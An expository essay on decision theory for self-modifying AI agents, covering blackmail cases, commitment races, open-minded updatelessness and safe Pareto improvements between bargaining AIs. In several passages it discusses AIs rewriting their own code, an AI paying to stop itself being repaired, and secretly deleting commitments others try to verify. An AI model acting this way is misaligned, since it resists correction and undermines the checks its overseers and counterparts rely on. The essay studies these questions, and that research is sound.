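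Now suppose the agent doesn't rewrite itself before the copying, but each copy can do so before the game. Each copy now regards the other as a separate agent whose choice it can't affect, so neither rewrites itself and both defect. The agent's preferences are the same as they were before the copying, but it treats more facts as fixed as time passes. Soares and Fallenstein describe this as a drift in what the agent is optimising for, which the agent stops by rewriting itself early.

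In the running example, a causal target that judges by U and never rewrites itself would concede to every default threat, because it would rather lose 10 than 100, and would ignore every surrogate threat. Threateners would therefore always make the default threat and collect 10. If the target rewrites itself before they look, it can reduce its loss to 6 by conceding to 60% of threats of either kind. It can also refuse every threat, which is better than losing 10 if fewer than 10% of threateners would go ahead regardless. In both cases, the causal agent chooses to give up its freedom to decide case by case.

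Soares and Fallenstein also describe what the agent becomes. At the time of the rewrite, t, the agent changes itself to follow, from then on, whatever policy looks best by causal reasoning at t. It won't want to undo this later, because under its new rule it evaluates that choice from the standpoint of t as well. From that standpoint, an agent that will later undo its commitments is worth no more than one that never made them.

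The rewritten agent looks updateless to anyone who reads its code after t, and it honours its commitments to them, because the rewrite affects what they see. But someone who copied the code before t will base their prediction on that copy. The rewrite can't causally affect that prediction, so the agent permanently treats it as fixed and doesn't honour its commitments to that person.

### A blackmail case that turns on the date

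Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the gap with a wealthy AI that trades on the stock market and a researcher who can predict it perfectly from its source code. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and the researcher will deactivate it only if the AI pays $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if sure that the AI will pay.

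Once the virus is out, a causal AI pays, because it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, but would not release it against an AI that was certain to refuse. So a causal AI that learns of the danger before the researcher gets its code will rewrite itself to refuse.

In the version called Retro Blackmail, the researcher already has the AI's original code. The AI finds this out and can still rewrite itself before the researcher decides what to do. The researcher knows this and has to predict from the original code whether the AI will rewrite itself.

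A causal AI reasons that its decision now has no effect on what its old code implies. If the researcher has concluded that the AI will rewrite itself and refuse, no virus is coming, whatever the AI does. If the researcher has concluded that the AI will pay, the virus is coming, and the AI will need to be able to pay. Rewriting itself can only hurt, so the AI leaves its code alone. The researcher predicts this from the old code and releases the virus.

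| Loss in $ millions | Researcher reads the code after any rewrite | Researcher has only the original code |
|---|---|---|
| Causal AI that never rewrites itself | 100 | 100 |
| Causal AI that rewrites itself before bargaining | 0 | 100 |
| AI that was updateless from the start | 0 | 0 |

The updateless AI gets 0 in the last column because it regards the researcher's prediction and its own decision as results of the same procedure. If the procedure returns "refuse", the prediction is also "refuse".

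A causal AI would not only decline the cure. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that if it is certain the virus is coming, it might pay $49 million to stop somebody from repairing it, because being made to refuse would cost it an extra $50 million. Thinking of the problem earlier would not have helped either. Even before anyone takes its original code, the AI regards a future researcher's model of that code as a separate agent, so it sees no benefit in resolving to refuse such demands.

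The gap could be large in practice. Developers keep earlier versions of their systems, and some publish them for anyone to download. People can use these copies to predict what a system will do after it has rewritten itself. In the running example, a target that has rewritten itself to take spheres seriously would lose 6 to a threatener that reads its new code. It would still concede every time to a threatener that relies on its old code, and would lose 10. The sooner a causal agent rewrites itself, the fewer people will have a prediction about it that it believes it can't influence.

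### Following a policy into a known loss

Suppose the researcher makes a mistake and releases the virus against an updateless AI. The AI sees that the virus is out and knows that it can no longer prevent the release and that refusing to pay will lose it $50 million more than paying, but it still refuses. Critics of the updateless view think this is plainly irrational, much as Parfit thought it absurd to die over a coconut. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz published his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper as *On Functional Decision Theory*, partly to explain why he thinks their theory is wrong and partly why it has had trouble gaining a following in academic philosophy.

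Causal decision theorists traditionally argue from dominance, the principle that one should choose an act that does better whatever else is true. Their standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in one box only if it predicted that you would leave behind a second box containing a thousand. Whatever is in the first box, you get a thousand dollars more by taking both. The argument is most compelling if the boxes are transparent and you can see that both are full. Yudkowsky and Soares admit to finding it somewhat compelling, but they think this comes from imagining that one could break free of the facts that determine one's choice. If the predictor is reliable, people who would take both boxes don't find both of them full.

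A defender of updatelessness can argue that refusing loses less on average if the researcher is accurate enough. Suppose the researcher misjudges the AI with probability e, whichever policy it has. An AI that refuses faces the virus only when the researcher misjudges it, so it loses an average of $150e million. An AI that pays loses an average of $100(1 − e) million. Refusing is better if e is below 40%, so the researcher doesn't have to be especially good at judging the AI. The running example requires more accuracy, because refusing a default threat loses 100 and conceding loses only 10. An agent that always refuses then does better than one that always concedes only if the error rate is below about 9%.

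The critic already agrees that it is good to be an AI that refuses and objects only to refusing once the mistake has happened, so these averages don't answer the objection. Soares and Fallenstein come closer to an answer when they describe an updateless AI as acting as if it can't tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only part of the researcher's prediction. This uncertainty is reasonable if the researcher predicts the AI's behavior by running a copy of it and showing the copy a fake virus, because the AI might be the copy, and the copy's refusal would prevent the release. The answer is much weaker if the researcher predicts the behavior only by studying the code, because there may then be no copy for the AI to be.

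Yudkowsky and Soares instead question what the critic means by "rational". They expect a correct decision theory to endorse its own use, but causal decision theory doesn't, because an agent using it would, if it could, stop using it for future problems of this kind. They prefer to reserve "rational" for procedures that our best theory of how to act would endorse. They add that if causal decision theory were correct, one might have to hide the textbooks from loved ones, because adopting the theory could leave them worse off.

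Parfit's work suggests the critic would respond that a correct theory can recommend becoming an agent that doesn't follow it, just as someone can rationally take a drug that makes him act irrationally, and that this isn't a flaw in the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares are judging procedures while the critic is judging acts, and no further fact seems able to settle which of them is using the word "rational" correctly.

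The dispute has less bearing on whether an agent would keep its commitments. An updateless agent that reads Schwarz's report might consider becoming causal, but it would evaluate the change as a policy. Against threateners who can foresee the change, it would expect to lose 10 per threat instead of 6, so by its own standard it should stay updateless. The agent would change only if the argument or its designers altered that standard.

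### Attitudes that may not correct themselves

A causal agent is in a similar position with predictions based on its old code. In a 2026 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni states the general claim that attitudes to decision theory aren't self-correcting, crediting it to Cooper and colleagues. DiGiovanni then asks how far future AIs' willingness to use safe Pareto improvements might depend on the attitudes of earlier AIs and humans, even if nobody has deliberately locked those attitudes in. DiGiovanni leaves the question open and hopes to hand it to AI research assistants.

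Retro Blackmail helps explain why the claim is plausible. An agent that is wrong about the price of platinum will lose money until it notices its error. A causal AI that keeps paying the researcher also loses money, but it doesn't see this as evidence of a mistake, because it thinks it chose the best option still open to it each time. It sees that AIs that refuse to pay aren't blackmailed, and concludes that they were lucky to start out with different code. An updateless AI that loses $150 million because of a faulty prediction doesn't see its loss as evidence of a mistake either, since its policy allowed for occasional losses. The two AIs could agree on every fact about what happened and still disagree about what to do next time.

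The causal agent does partly correct itself. If it foresees bargaining and can rewrite itself, it comes to agree with the updateless agent about how to treat anyone who reads its code after the rewrite. But it doesn't change how it responds to predictions made before then. So two self-modifying agents with the same goals could permanently treat the same threatener differently, because they began with different decision theories or because one rewrote itself a year later than the other.

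According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a survey of models from early 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable language models were more likely to take only one box in Newcomb's problem. If this continued, greater ability might bring AI systems closer to the updateless view without anybody intending it. But the correlation doesn't show that the models corrected a mistake, since they may have absorbed the preference from what people write about the problem. Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by how good the news of choosing it would be, also recommends taking one box, and it has its own problems with blackmail.

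Training can also push a model the other way. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes training the language model Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns high scores. The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt and scored each answer by the points it would earn on average against the others. This scoring treats the other answers as fixed, as a causal agent does. If half the answers cooperate, a cooperator scores about −0.07 under their payoffs and a defector about 1.07. An answer that defects can never score below the group's average, so training favours defection, although all 16 would score more if they all cooperated than if they all defected.

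After 70 steps of this training, the model was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory when the researchers asked it which theory is correct. They also gave it 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory. Its answers to 24 of them changed from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and its answers to 2 changed in the opposite direction. The training included none of these questions, so what the model learned in one kind of game had also changed its answers about decision theory in general.

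The researchers designed the experiment to produce this effect with few resources. They think developers are very unlikely to train a commercial model on games so close to the prisoner's dilemma, and that training for the preferred attitudes might easily undo the change. The experiment also measured opinions, and a model that praises causal decision theory won't necessarily abandon a bargaining policy when keeping it puts the model at a disadvantage. But when the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which theory is correct, for comparison, each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. If training can change an agent's attitude to decision theory this much, it may have as much influence on whether the agent keeps a policy without being bound to it.

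## The objection that a fixed policy inherits early mistakes

An agent that keeps a policy, whether because it is updateless or because it has rewritten itself, will go on acting on the beliefs behind that policy even after learning that they are wrong. The problem is easiest to see in a fixed concession policy, which turns early guesses about fairness and other agents' payoffs into exact probabilities.

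### A rule for unfair offers

Suppose two agents have 100 to divide and get nothing unless they agree. The responder thinks an equal split is fair, but the proposer wants 60 and offers 40. If the responder always accepts such offers, it will keep getting them, but if it always refuses, both agents get nothing whenever they honestly disagree about fairness.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposes a middle course in which an agent accepts less than its fair share only if the other side also ends up with less than a fair deal would have given it. In his example, two players can get 12 each by cooperating throughout a repeated game, or 8 each by never cooperating. One player thinks 12 each is fair, and the other thinks it deserves 13 against 11. The first player should refuse 11 for itself and 13 for the other, which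 would reward the other for its idea of fairness, but it can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other. The other player then gets 1 less than equal shares would have given it, and both still do better than 8. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalises the rule by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

In a later version of the rule, the responder accepts offers below an equal split only some of the time. A proposer that keeps 60 out of 100 would average 50 if the responder accepted five times in six, so the responder accepts slightly less often, say with probability 0.8. The proposer then expects 0.8 × 60 = 48, which is less than the 50 it would get from an equal split. The responder expects 0.8 × 40 = 32.

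The responder could accept and get 40 for certain, so applying the rule lowers its expected payoff by 8. If its random draw comes up "refuse", it loses the full 40 by keeping to the rule, and that is when it has most reason to rewrite itself. Even so, this policy is much easier to keep than a refusal to yield to threats. If the responder accepts as often as the rule allows, its expected loss never exceeds about 8.6, whatever the offer. In the running example, by contrast, a target that concedes to only 10% of default threats gives up 81 whenever someone threatens it anyway.

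When some responders drop the rule, it becomes less useful to the others. If a share q of responders always accept 40, a proposer that can't tell them apart expects 60q + 48(1 − q) from demanding 60, which is more than 50 once q exceeds one sixth. The others could deter the demand again by accepting only half of such offers, as long as fewer than two thirds of responders had dropped the rule. But they would then lose an average of 20 each time they received such an offer, instead of 8.

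A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggests an arrangement that wastes less. Each side receives the share the other thinks it deserves, so here the responder gets 40 and the proposer 50, which is better for both than 32 and 48. But the proposer would get 50 no matter how little it thought the responder deserved, so it would lose nothing by lowering that figure or threatening to. Under Yudkowsky's rule, a proposer that skews its idea of fairness ends up with less.

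### Beliefs built into the rule

The rule doesn't determine which split is fair. Yudkowsky assumes a "magical" solution to that problem and considers only how to use the solution. He also warns that the responder must account for the proposer's alternatives. Suppose a proposer that is refused can make the same offer to a second responder, who also accepts with probability 0.8. The proposer now gets its 60 with probability 0.96, for an expected 57.6, so the unfair offer is worth making. To deter it, both responders would have to accept less than about 59% of the time. A responder that fixed its policy at 0.8 before it knew about the second responder would keep attracting unfair offers.

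A similar mistake about a threatener can do far more harm. In the running example, the threatener loses 2 by carrying out the default threat, so it has no reason to threaten a target that concedes 10% of the time. If it actually loses only 0.5, a threat against that target is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so it makes the threat, and the target expects to lose 91. Conceding only 4% of the time would have been enough to deter it.

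That correction would make the target firmer, so a threatener has no reason to encourage it. Corrections that would make the target more lenient are harder to trust. Suppose the responder learns that the proposer did most of the work that produced the 100, and that a 60 to 40 split was fair after all. If the responder keeps its old rule, it loses a fifth of these deals unnecessarily. But every proposer would like the responder to believe this, whether or not it is true.

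One reader of Yudkowsky's post says that agents which change their idea of fairness to suit other agents are trivially exploitable. Another replies that this depends on which changes they allow, because an agent that revises its idea only in its own favour can't be exploited that way. If both sides did this, their demands would move further apart and they would agree less often. Yudkowsky requires that an agent not adapt its list of acceptable deals to the other side in a way that rewards skewed claims about fairness. The agent may still learn about the work, but only from evidence the proposer couldn't easily manufacture.

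### Why agents commit before they know enough

Agents would make fewer of these mistakes if they learned more before committing, but Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, explains why they may not wait. An agent that chooses only by expected consequences tends to give in to credible commitments already in place, and will make its own if it expects others to give in. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins. Each agent therefore gains by committing before it learns what the others have done, although they would all do better if everyone learned more first.

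What each agent knows matters more than which one commits first in time. An agent has lost the race once it knows about the other's commitment, even if it only predicted that commitment. Kokotajlo therefore expects pressure to commit before thinking for long, especially where others can observe an agent's thoughts and base decisions on them.

In his example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One counts as bullying any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution would give. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Years later they meet and fight an all-out war, though neither had meant to exploit anyone.

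The two standards can differ substantially. Suppose there are 100 units to divide and the second AI can't use more than 50. The Nash solution gives each side 50. The first AI could get at most 100 and the second at most 50, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of its maximum, or about 67 and 33. If the first AI uses Kalai-Smorodinsky and the second uses Nash, they demand 67 and 50, and each considers the other to be demanding more than its fair share.

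One objection is that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would foresee this problem and make a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes AIs to commit before they become wiser. Another objection is that an AI that rushes into commitments would also fall for many other arguments for acting before it is too late, and so would be too foolish to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but he has felt the temptation himself. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that he couldn't bind himself to anything at the time.

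### Two demands for 60%

DiGiovanni describes a clash between two AIs that each demand 60%. The demands add up to 120%, and neither AI can lower its own. A delay in checking what the other side has done is enough to cause this, even if the AIs agree about what is fair.

A natural remedy is a clause that revokes the demand if the other side turns out to have made an incompatible one. DiGiovanni explains in a footnote that the AIs may reject such a clause because each may reason that the other will see it and exploit it by demanding more. For example, suppose that a revocable demand falls to 40 when it meets a firm one, that two revocable demands lead to an equal split, and that two firm demands leave both sides with nothing.

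| What an AI gets | If the other's demand is firm | If the other's demand is revocable |
|---|---|---|
| Firm demand for 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Revocable demand for 60 | 40 | 50 |

The clause recreates the game of Chicken. An AI does better to make a firm demand if it is more than 80% sure the other's demand is revocable. If each side also loses 100 in a clash, that threshold rises to 93%. Two AIs that haven't yet seen each other's commitments can both be that confident, and both will then make firm demands.

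A better clause, based on Yudkowsky's rule, would revoke the demand only some of the time. If an AI gives way to a firm demand with probability 0.8, the other side expects 48, less than the 50 it would have got by making its own demand revocable. If the other side would lose 100 in a clash, the AI can give way 93% of the time and the other side still expects only 48.8. The AI therefore has to risk conflict less often when conflict would be worse for the other side.

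This improved clause deters the other AI from making a firm demand only if that AI knows about the clause before locking in its demand. It doesn't help if both AIs locked in firm demands before either could see the other's commitment, unless they also provided for renegotiating after a clash.

### Staying fixed or learning

Updateless AIs could inherit early mistakes too, even though they need no lock to keep their policies. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a whole set of commitments at once, so agents have an incentive to do it early, when they know little.

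An updateless agent can still learn, because it can make any of its acts depend on any future observation, provided its early beliefs favour doing so. But it must choose which observations its acts will depend on. If its demand depends on what the other side does, it can back down in time to prevent a clash, but the other side can use this to control it. Making a demand that doesn't depend on the other side prevents this manipulation but also leaves the agent unable to back down.

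In the table, this is the choice between a revocable demand and a firm one. An agent that starts out 75% sure that the other's demand is revocable will choose a revocable demand, but one that starts out 85% sure will choose a firm one. If two updateless agents both start at 85%, they both get nothing, even though each followed the best policy given its early beliefs. Better reasoning from those beliefs wouldn't have helped, because the beliefs were wrong.

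Learning everything first and then deciding which information to use would not solve the problem, because that decision would depend on everything the agent had learned, including the other side's firm demand. As a compromise, the agent could learn freely from calculation but not from observation, so that it never has a reason to stop thinking. But an agent can often calculate what an opponent will do, and an opponent that wants its firmness known can make the calculation easy.

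Greater intelligence may not settle the matter, because the opponents become more intelligent too. They get better at reaching agreement, but also at getting a little more than their share. It is unclear which ability improves faster, and the answer could differ between agents with different histories.

### Reopening a policy for possibilities the agent had missed

An agent might instead keep its policy when it learns ordinary news and reconsider it only when it discovers a possibility it had never thought of. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) develop this proposal in *Open-minded updatelessness* because they worry that early AIs will commit themselves before imagining the possibilities that matter, such as other bargainers' ideas of fairness. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a short summary that Demski edited in 2026, describes the idea as allowing some changes in the agent's probabilities without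 letting it update fully on evidence.

Macé and colleagues illustrate this objection with a version of Chicken in which a driver faces a predictor that foresees her policy perfectly. The predictor moves first, and she sees its move before she chooses. She loses 10 in a crash, 1 if she swerves while the predictor drives on, and nothing if she drives on while the predictor swerves. An ordinary predictor drives on only if it foresees that she will swerve, while a "crazy" one always drives on.

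If a share c of predictors are crazy, she loses 10c on average by always driving on. If her policy is to swerve whenever the predictor drives on, both kinds of predictor will drive on and she loses 1. So she should always drive on if fewer than 10% of predictors are crazy.

Now suppose that she has never thought of crazy predictors. She has adopted the policy of always driving on and expects the predictor to swerve, but it drives on. Then it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors might be crazy. A closed-minded updateless driver ignores the new idea and keeps going. An open-minded one asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the start, if she had thought of them, and switches to the policy that would have been best given that probability. She swerves if the probability is 50%, but drives on if it is 5%, even though a predictor is coming straight at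 her.

An ordinary predictor can exploit this. If it foresees that she will think of crazy predictors and swerve, it drives on just to give her the idea, and she loses 1 to an opponent that would otherwise have swerved. Macé and colleagues define a second version of open-mindedness, which keeps the old policy wherever a revision would make the agent exploitable. A driver who follows this version loses 10 if the predictor really is crazy. They show that no version can always be both unexploitable and best by the agent's revised starting beliefs. They prefer the first version because they think the second gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation.

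This exception doesn't let an agent reopen every commitment that leads to a loss. Suppose the target in the running example has adopted a policy of refusing every threat and has never considered stubborn threateners, who would go ahead regardless. If the prospect of a loss were enough to reopen the policy, the target would concede as soon as it met one. An open-minded target instead asks what share of threateners it should have expected to be stubborn. If that share is 5%, then judged from the start, refusing loses 5 on average and conceding to every threatener loses 10, so the target refuses and accepts the loss of 100. If it had already considered stubborn threateners when it chose the policy, meeting one wouldn't give it a reason to reopen the policy.

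The commitment therefore stands as long as the agent is careful about the probabilities it gives to new ideas. But Macé and colleagues leave open how the agent should set these probabilities, and the principles they discuss for setting them may change as the agent reflects. An agent with limited understanding will always have overlooked something, so a threatener could look for an overlooked possibility that the target would consider fairly likely under its principles. A self-modifying agent that wanted to escape its commitment could also adopt principles under which it could do so, much as it could change its values to escape an assurance under Gauthier's allowance for changed priorities. Fixing the principles in advance would prevent this, but the agent might then be stuck with bad ones.

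Macé and colleagues also ask when an open-minded agent would choose to become closed-minded. They think it would do so only if open-mindedness takes more computation, if the agent fears that open-mindedness will lead it to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or if others respond differently to a closed-minded agent. For example, a closed-minded policy may be easier for others to simulate, and so more effective as a commitment. This last condition seems likely to hold in a commitment race, where closed-mindedness does the most damage.

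### Threateners who committed first

Commenters on DiGiovanni's agenda have argued about whether capable AIs would get into such races. One side holds that it isn't rational to threaten an agent that never yields, or that yields too rarely for threats to benefit the threatener. On this view, it makes no difference who committed first, because the target follows its rule either way and threateners that understand the rule leave it alone. The other side answers that this assumes the threatener knows the target's policy, when it may have committed earlier, while expecting a different policy.

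In the running example, a threatener that commits without checking whether its target would concede gains on average when more than one sixth of targets concede. It would gain more by checking first and threatening only those that would, so defenders of the rule can fairly ask why a rational threatener wouldn't wait.

A threatener might commit early instead of waiting if some targets are waverers, which would commit to refusing if they had time but would concede to a threatener that had already committed. An early threatener gains 10 from each waverer and loses 2 on each steadfast refuser, a target that refuses regardless, so committing early is better than waiting if there is more than one waverer for every five steadfast refusers. Each steadfast refuser it meets loses 100.

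The defenders are right about threateners that read the target's policy before committing, and their rule may still be the best one for the target. But it can't protect the target from a threatener that committed on a wrong guess. How often that happens depends on how many targets threateners expect to give way, and an agent known to be able to rewrite itself looks like one that might. Steadfast agents therefore suffer because others would give way, unless threateners can tell them apart before committing.

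## The view that other parties must hold the commitment in place

Threateners can tell a steadfast agent from a wavering one only if they can check. On another view, which treats this check as central, a bargaining commitment lasts if other parties can verify it, make their own conduct depend on it, and notice when the agent removes it. An agent that drops the commitment then loses whatever the others were doing in return, so it has a reason to keep the commitment even if it doesn't value it.

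In the running example, even a target that judges everything by U should keep V if the threatener reads the target's code just before choosing a threat, because deleting V would bring back the default threat. The threatener doesn't have to read the code every time, since a chance of discovery above about 13% is enough to deter a secret deletion.

How closely other parties check a commitment depends on how much they have at stake. A partner in the joint venture expects to lose 46 if another member threatens it, so it would pay a good deal to monitor the members' refusals to make threats. A threatener gains only 0.04 by making the surrogate threat instead of the default one, so it would pay almost nothing to confirm that V is still there. The target gains 40 from the same substitution, so it will probably have to pay for the inspection.

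### Changes that leave nobody worse off

Other parties are more likely to help keep a commitment that benefits them too. Safe Pareto improvements have this property by definition. In DiGiovanni's version, p is the list of programs that the agents will follow, where a program is a conditional commitment that sets one agent's action according to the other agents' programs. P is the set of lists they might end up with. A transformation f, which replaces each list with another, is a safe Pareto improvement if

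wᵢ(f(p)) ≥ wᵢ(p) for every agent i and every p in P,

where wᵢ is agent i's payoff by its own values. The improvement is safe because it holds for every p. The agents may have no idea how they or their delegates will bargain, and they don't have to agree on what is fair. Kokotajlo's two warring AIs could both keep their standards of fairness and change only what happens when the standards clash.

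*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two parties, A and B, who would by default fight over a territory. They could instead hold a lottery for it in which each side's chance equals its chance of winning the war. Suppose the territory is worth 100 to either side, A would win the war 70% of the time, and fighting would lower each side's payoff by 20. Fighting is then worth 50 to A and 10 to B, while the lottery is worth 70 to A and 30 to B.

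The definition covers several ways of making the change. Oesterheld and Conitzer, who introduced the idea, keep the delegates' way of playing fixed but change the game, as when the two parliaments tell their commissions to leave the armies at home. They assume that the delegates avoid options that are always worse than some other option and play two games with the same structure in the same way. According to DiGiovanni's summary of their 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld let the delegates play a separate "token game", and a rule agreed in advance turns each of its results into an outcome of the real game.

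None of these definitions binds anyone to the arrangement afterwards. If A loses the lottery, it has nothing, and a war would still be worth 50 to it. An agent that can rewrite itself between the draw and the handover has a strong incentive to remove its commitment, unless the other side can prevent or penalize the change.

### Renegotiation programs

In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, two agents simultaneously submit programs. Each program reads the other's source code and returns an action, so each party's response to the other is written into its program.

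Their example is a pair of AI assistants arranging a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. A rigid assistant always chooses its own principal's favourite slot. A flexible one does the same unless it sees that the other is rigid, in which case it chooses the other principal's favourite. If these are the only two kinds, a principal does better with a rigid assistant whenever the other assistant is more than 25% likely to be flexible. If both principals believe the other's assistant is that likely to be flexible, both will use rigid assistants and no meeting will take place.

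A renegotiation program wraps a second procedure around a default program like these. It includes a renegotiation function, which maps each outcome to one that is at least as good for both sides, and in some cases better for at least one. Here the function might turn every mismatch into slot 3. The program then runs as follows:

- Line 1 checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program.
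- If it is, line 2 works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
- Line 3 checks whether both renegotiation functions give the same outcome for that result. If they do, line 4 plays this agent's part in the improved outcome.
- If they differ, lines 5 and 6 play this agent's part in the default result.
- If the other program isn't a renegotiation program at all, lines 7 and 8 run the default program against it.

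When both defaults are rigid, there is a mismatch at line 2, so both functions return slot 3 and each principal gets 1. Neither side has softened its demand, because line 2 uses the same ones as before.

Line 1 holds the arrangement in place. If a principal removes the wrapper from its program before submitting it, the program fails the check, the other side uses its rigid default, and the principal gets 0. Nobody has to decide to punish the removal, because the better outcome is available only to programs that pass.

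DiGiovanni gives a grimmer example, in which two agents negotiate over the values of a successor. A demands a 50% share. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Their renegotiation programs make the same demands, but if the demands clash, both propose that each side attempt a takeover without any doomsday devices. This is still a conflict, but a less destructive one. If A doesn't use a renegotiation program, B may still set off its device.

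### What each agent must assume

That everybody gains if everybody takes part doesn't mean each agent will want to. An agent might fear that its willingness to renegotiate will cost it bargaining power. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions it never does worse, by its own expectations, by adding the wrapper:

- Each agent can read the other's code exactly and recognise whether it follows the renegotiation template.
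- Both agents take part in the program game, submit independently and know each other's payoffs. Their programs always finish running.
- Each agent picks the program with the highest expected payoff given its beliefs about the other's program. The beliefs may be wrong.
- An agent that expects the same payoff with and without renegotiation chooses to renegotiate.
- Each agent is certain that nobody will punish renegotiation. If two programs fail to agree on an improvement, the other program must treat a renegotiation program exactly as it would treat the default inside it. The agent's own default must likewise treat a renegotiating counterpart as it would treat that counterpart's default.

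The proof takes any program without a wrapper and shows that adding one never lowers the payoff. If the counterpart won't renegotiate to the same outcome, the last assumption guarantees the same payoff as before, and if it will, the payoff is at least as high.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption about punishment. DiGiovanni and colleagues defend it by saying that a program has no apparent reason to respond differently to a renegotiation program that behaves no differently towards it. In the later agenda, DiGiovanni reports the objection that agents may set their demands by coarse facts, such as whether the counterpart uses safe Pareto improvements at all, because relying on finer details could leave them open to exploitation. An agent that has opted out of safe Pareto improvements might then demand more from those that haven't.

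The agents must also agree on which improvement to use. If one renegotiation function turns mismatches into slot 1 and the other turns them into slot 2, line 3 fails and the original problem returns. The paper's second algorithm therefore has each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept. This set can depend on what the other program would accept. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other, and if they don't, the defaults stand.

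Under similar assumptions about beliefs, DiGiovanni and colleagues show that each agent can then count on at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome, which they call the Pareto meet minimum. In the scheduling example, this is 1 for each agent. An agent can safely offer this much because the other side gets no more from the fallback than it would have got by conceding everything, so it gains nothing by provoking a clash. The paper also shows that agents won't always have a reason to go beyond this point.

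In the running example, the target's worst efficient outcome is handing over the resource, and the threatener's is getting nothing. Suppose the two agree to destroy the resource whenever the threatener would have carried out the default threat. After a refusal, the target then loses 10 instead of 100, and the threatener loses nothing instead of 2. If the target still concedes 60% of the time, its expected loss falls from 46 to 10 and the threatener's expected gain rises from 5.2 to 6.

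But the target now loses 10 whether it concedes or refuses, so it has little reason to go on conceding. If it always refused, the threatener would get nothing. (A related flaw affects the second algorithm as published. DiGiovanni says that it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation, and that it needs reworking.)

### What a threatener would ask of the target

A threatener that accepts a harmless surrogate for its threat therefore needs some assurance about how the target will bargain. DiGiovanni calls one such assurance concession equivalence. A target's policy is α-concession-equivalent if, for any demand, it is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible default threat that would be α times as bad for the threatener to carry out. If α is just above 1, the threatener slightly prefers the surrogate threat and has almost no reason to change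 what it demands.

A larger α compensates the threatener for the risk that the policy isn't genuine. In the running example, suppose there is a probability r that the target has secretly dropped the policy and will ignore a surrogate threat, though it would still concede to 60% of default threats. If carrying out the surrogate threat costs the threatener c, that threat is worth

(1 − r)(6 − 0.4c) − rc,

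compared with 5.2 for the default threat.

| Cost of the surrogate threat (c) | α | Largest r at which the threatener still prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1.05 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 6.1% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 9.5% |

Once r passed about 13%, a surrogate threat would stop appealing to threateners even if it required no resources. A target known to rewrite itself has to keep suspicion very low, or offer a surrogate that takes so few resources to attack that it may attract threateners who would otherwise have stayed away.

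Concession equivalence compares the target's responses to two kinds of threat, so it doesn't stop the target from becoming tougher towards both. DiGiovanni proposes two further conditions on how an agent sets its demands. Participation independence requires the demands to be the same as if the agent's counterpart hadn't taken part in the safe Pareto improvement. Foreknowledge independence requires them to be the same as if the agent had known, before setting them, that the counterpart wouldn't take part.

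An agent can meet the first condition and fail the second. In DiGiovanni's example, the agent demands 60% whether or not the counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known the counterpart wouldn't take part.

For example, suppose an agent's demand for 50 out of 100 is sure to succeed, while a demand for 60 succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise leads to a clash. If a clash loses the agent 100, demanding 60 is worth 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 100 = 28, so the agent demands 50. If the agent expects a safe Pareto improvement to turn the clash into an outcome worth 20, demanding 60 is worth 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52, so it demands 60. If the counterpart turns out not to take part once the agent has fixed that demand, the counterpart faces a 20% chance of a real clash instead of none.

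Participation independence protects the counterpart from being worse off for joining. A separate condition is needed to protect it from being worse off because such arrangements exist. DiGiovanni's simple argument for participation independence is that it leaves a counterpart that joins in no worse a bargaining position than one that refuses. The argument for the second condition is less clear, though some researchers consider that condition important. DiGiovanni expects that the definitions of both may change.

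The second condition is also much harder to check. A counterpart that can read an agent's program can work out what the agent would do against participants and non-participants, but it can't tell from the program why the agent chose it or what the agent would have chosen with different expectations. If the agent has rewritten itself since, the version that made the choice may no longer exist.

### The caravan and the bandits

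DiGiovanni links foreknowledge independence to an objection by the researcher Vojtech Kovarik, who argues that safe Pareto improvements work fully as intended only if everyone otherwise acts as though the improvements didn't exist. Kovarik's example is a merchant's caravan that bandits can ambush or leave alone.

The caravan's goods are worth 10, and each side needs food worth 1. If the bandits leave the caravan alone, they forage and get 0, and the caravan gets 9. If they ambush the caravan and it gives in, goods worth 2 are trampled and the two sides split the rest, leaving each with 3 after food. If it resists, both get −2.

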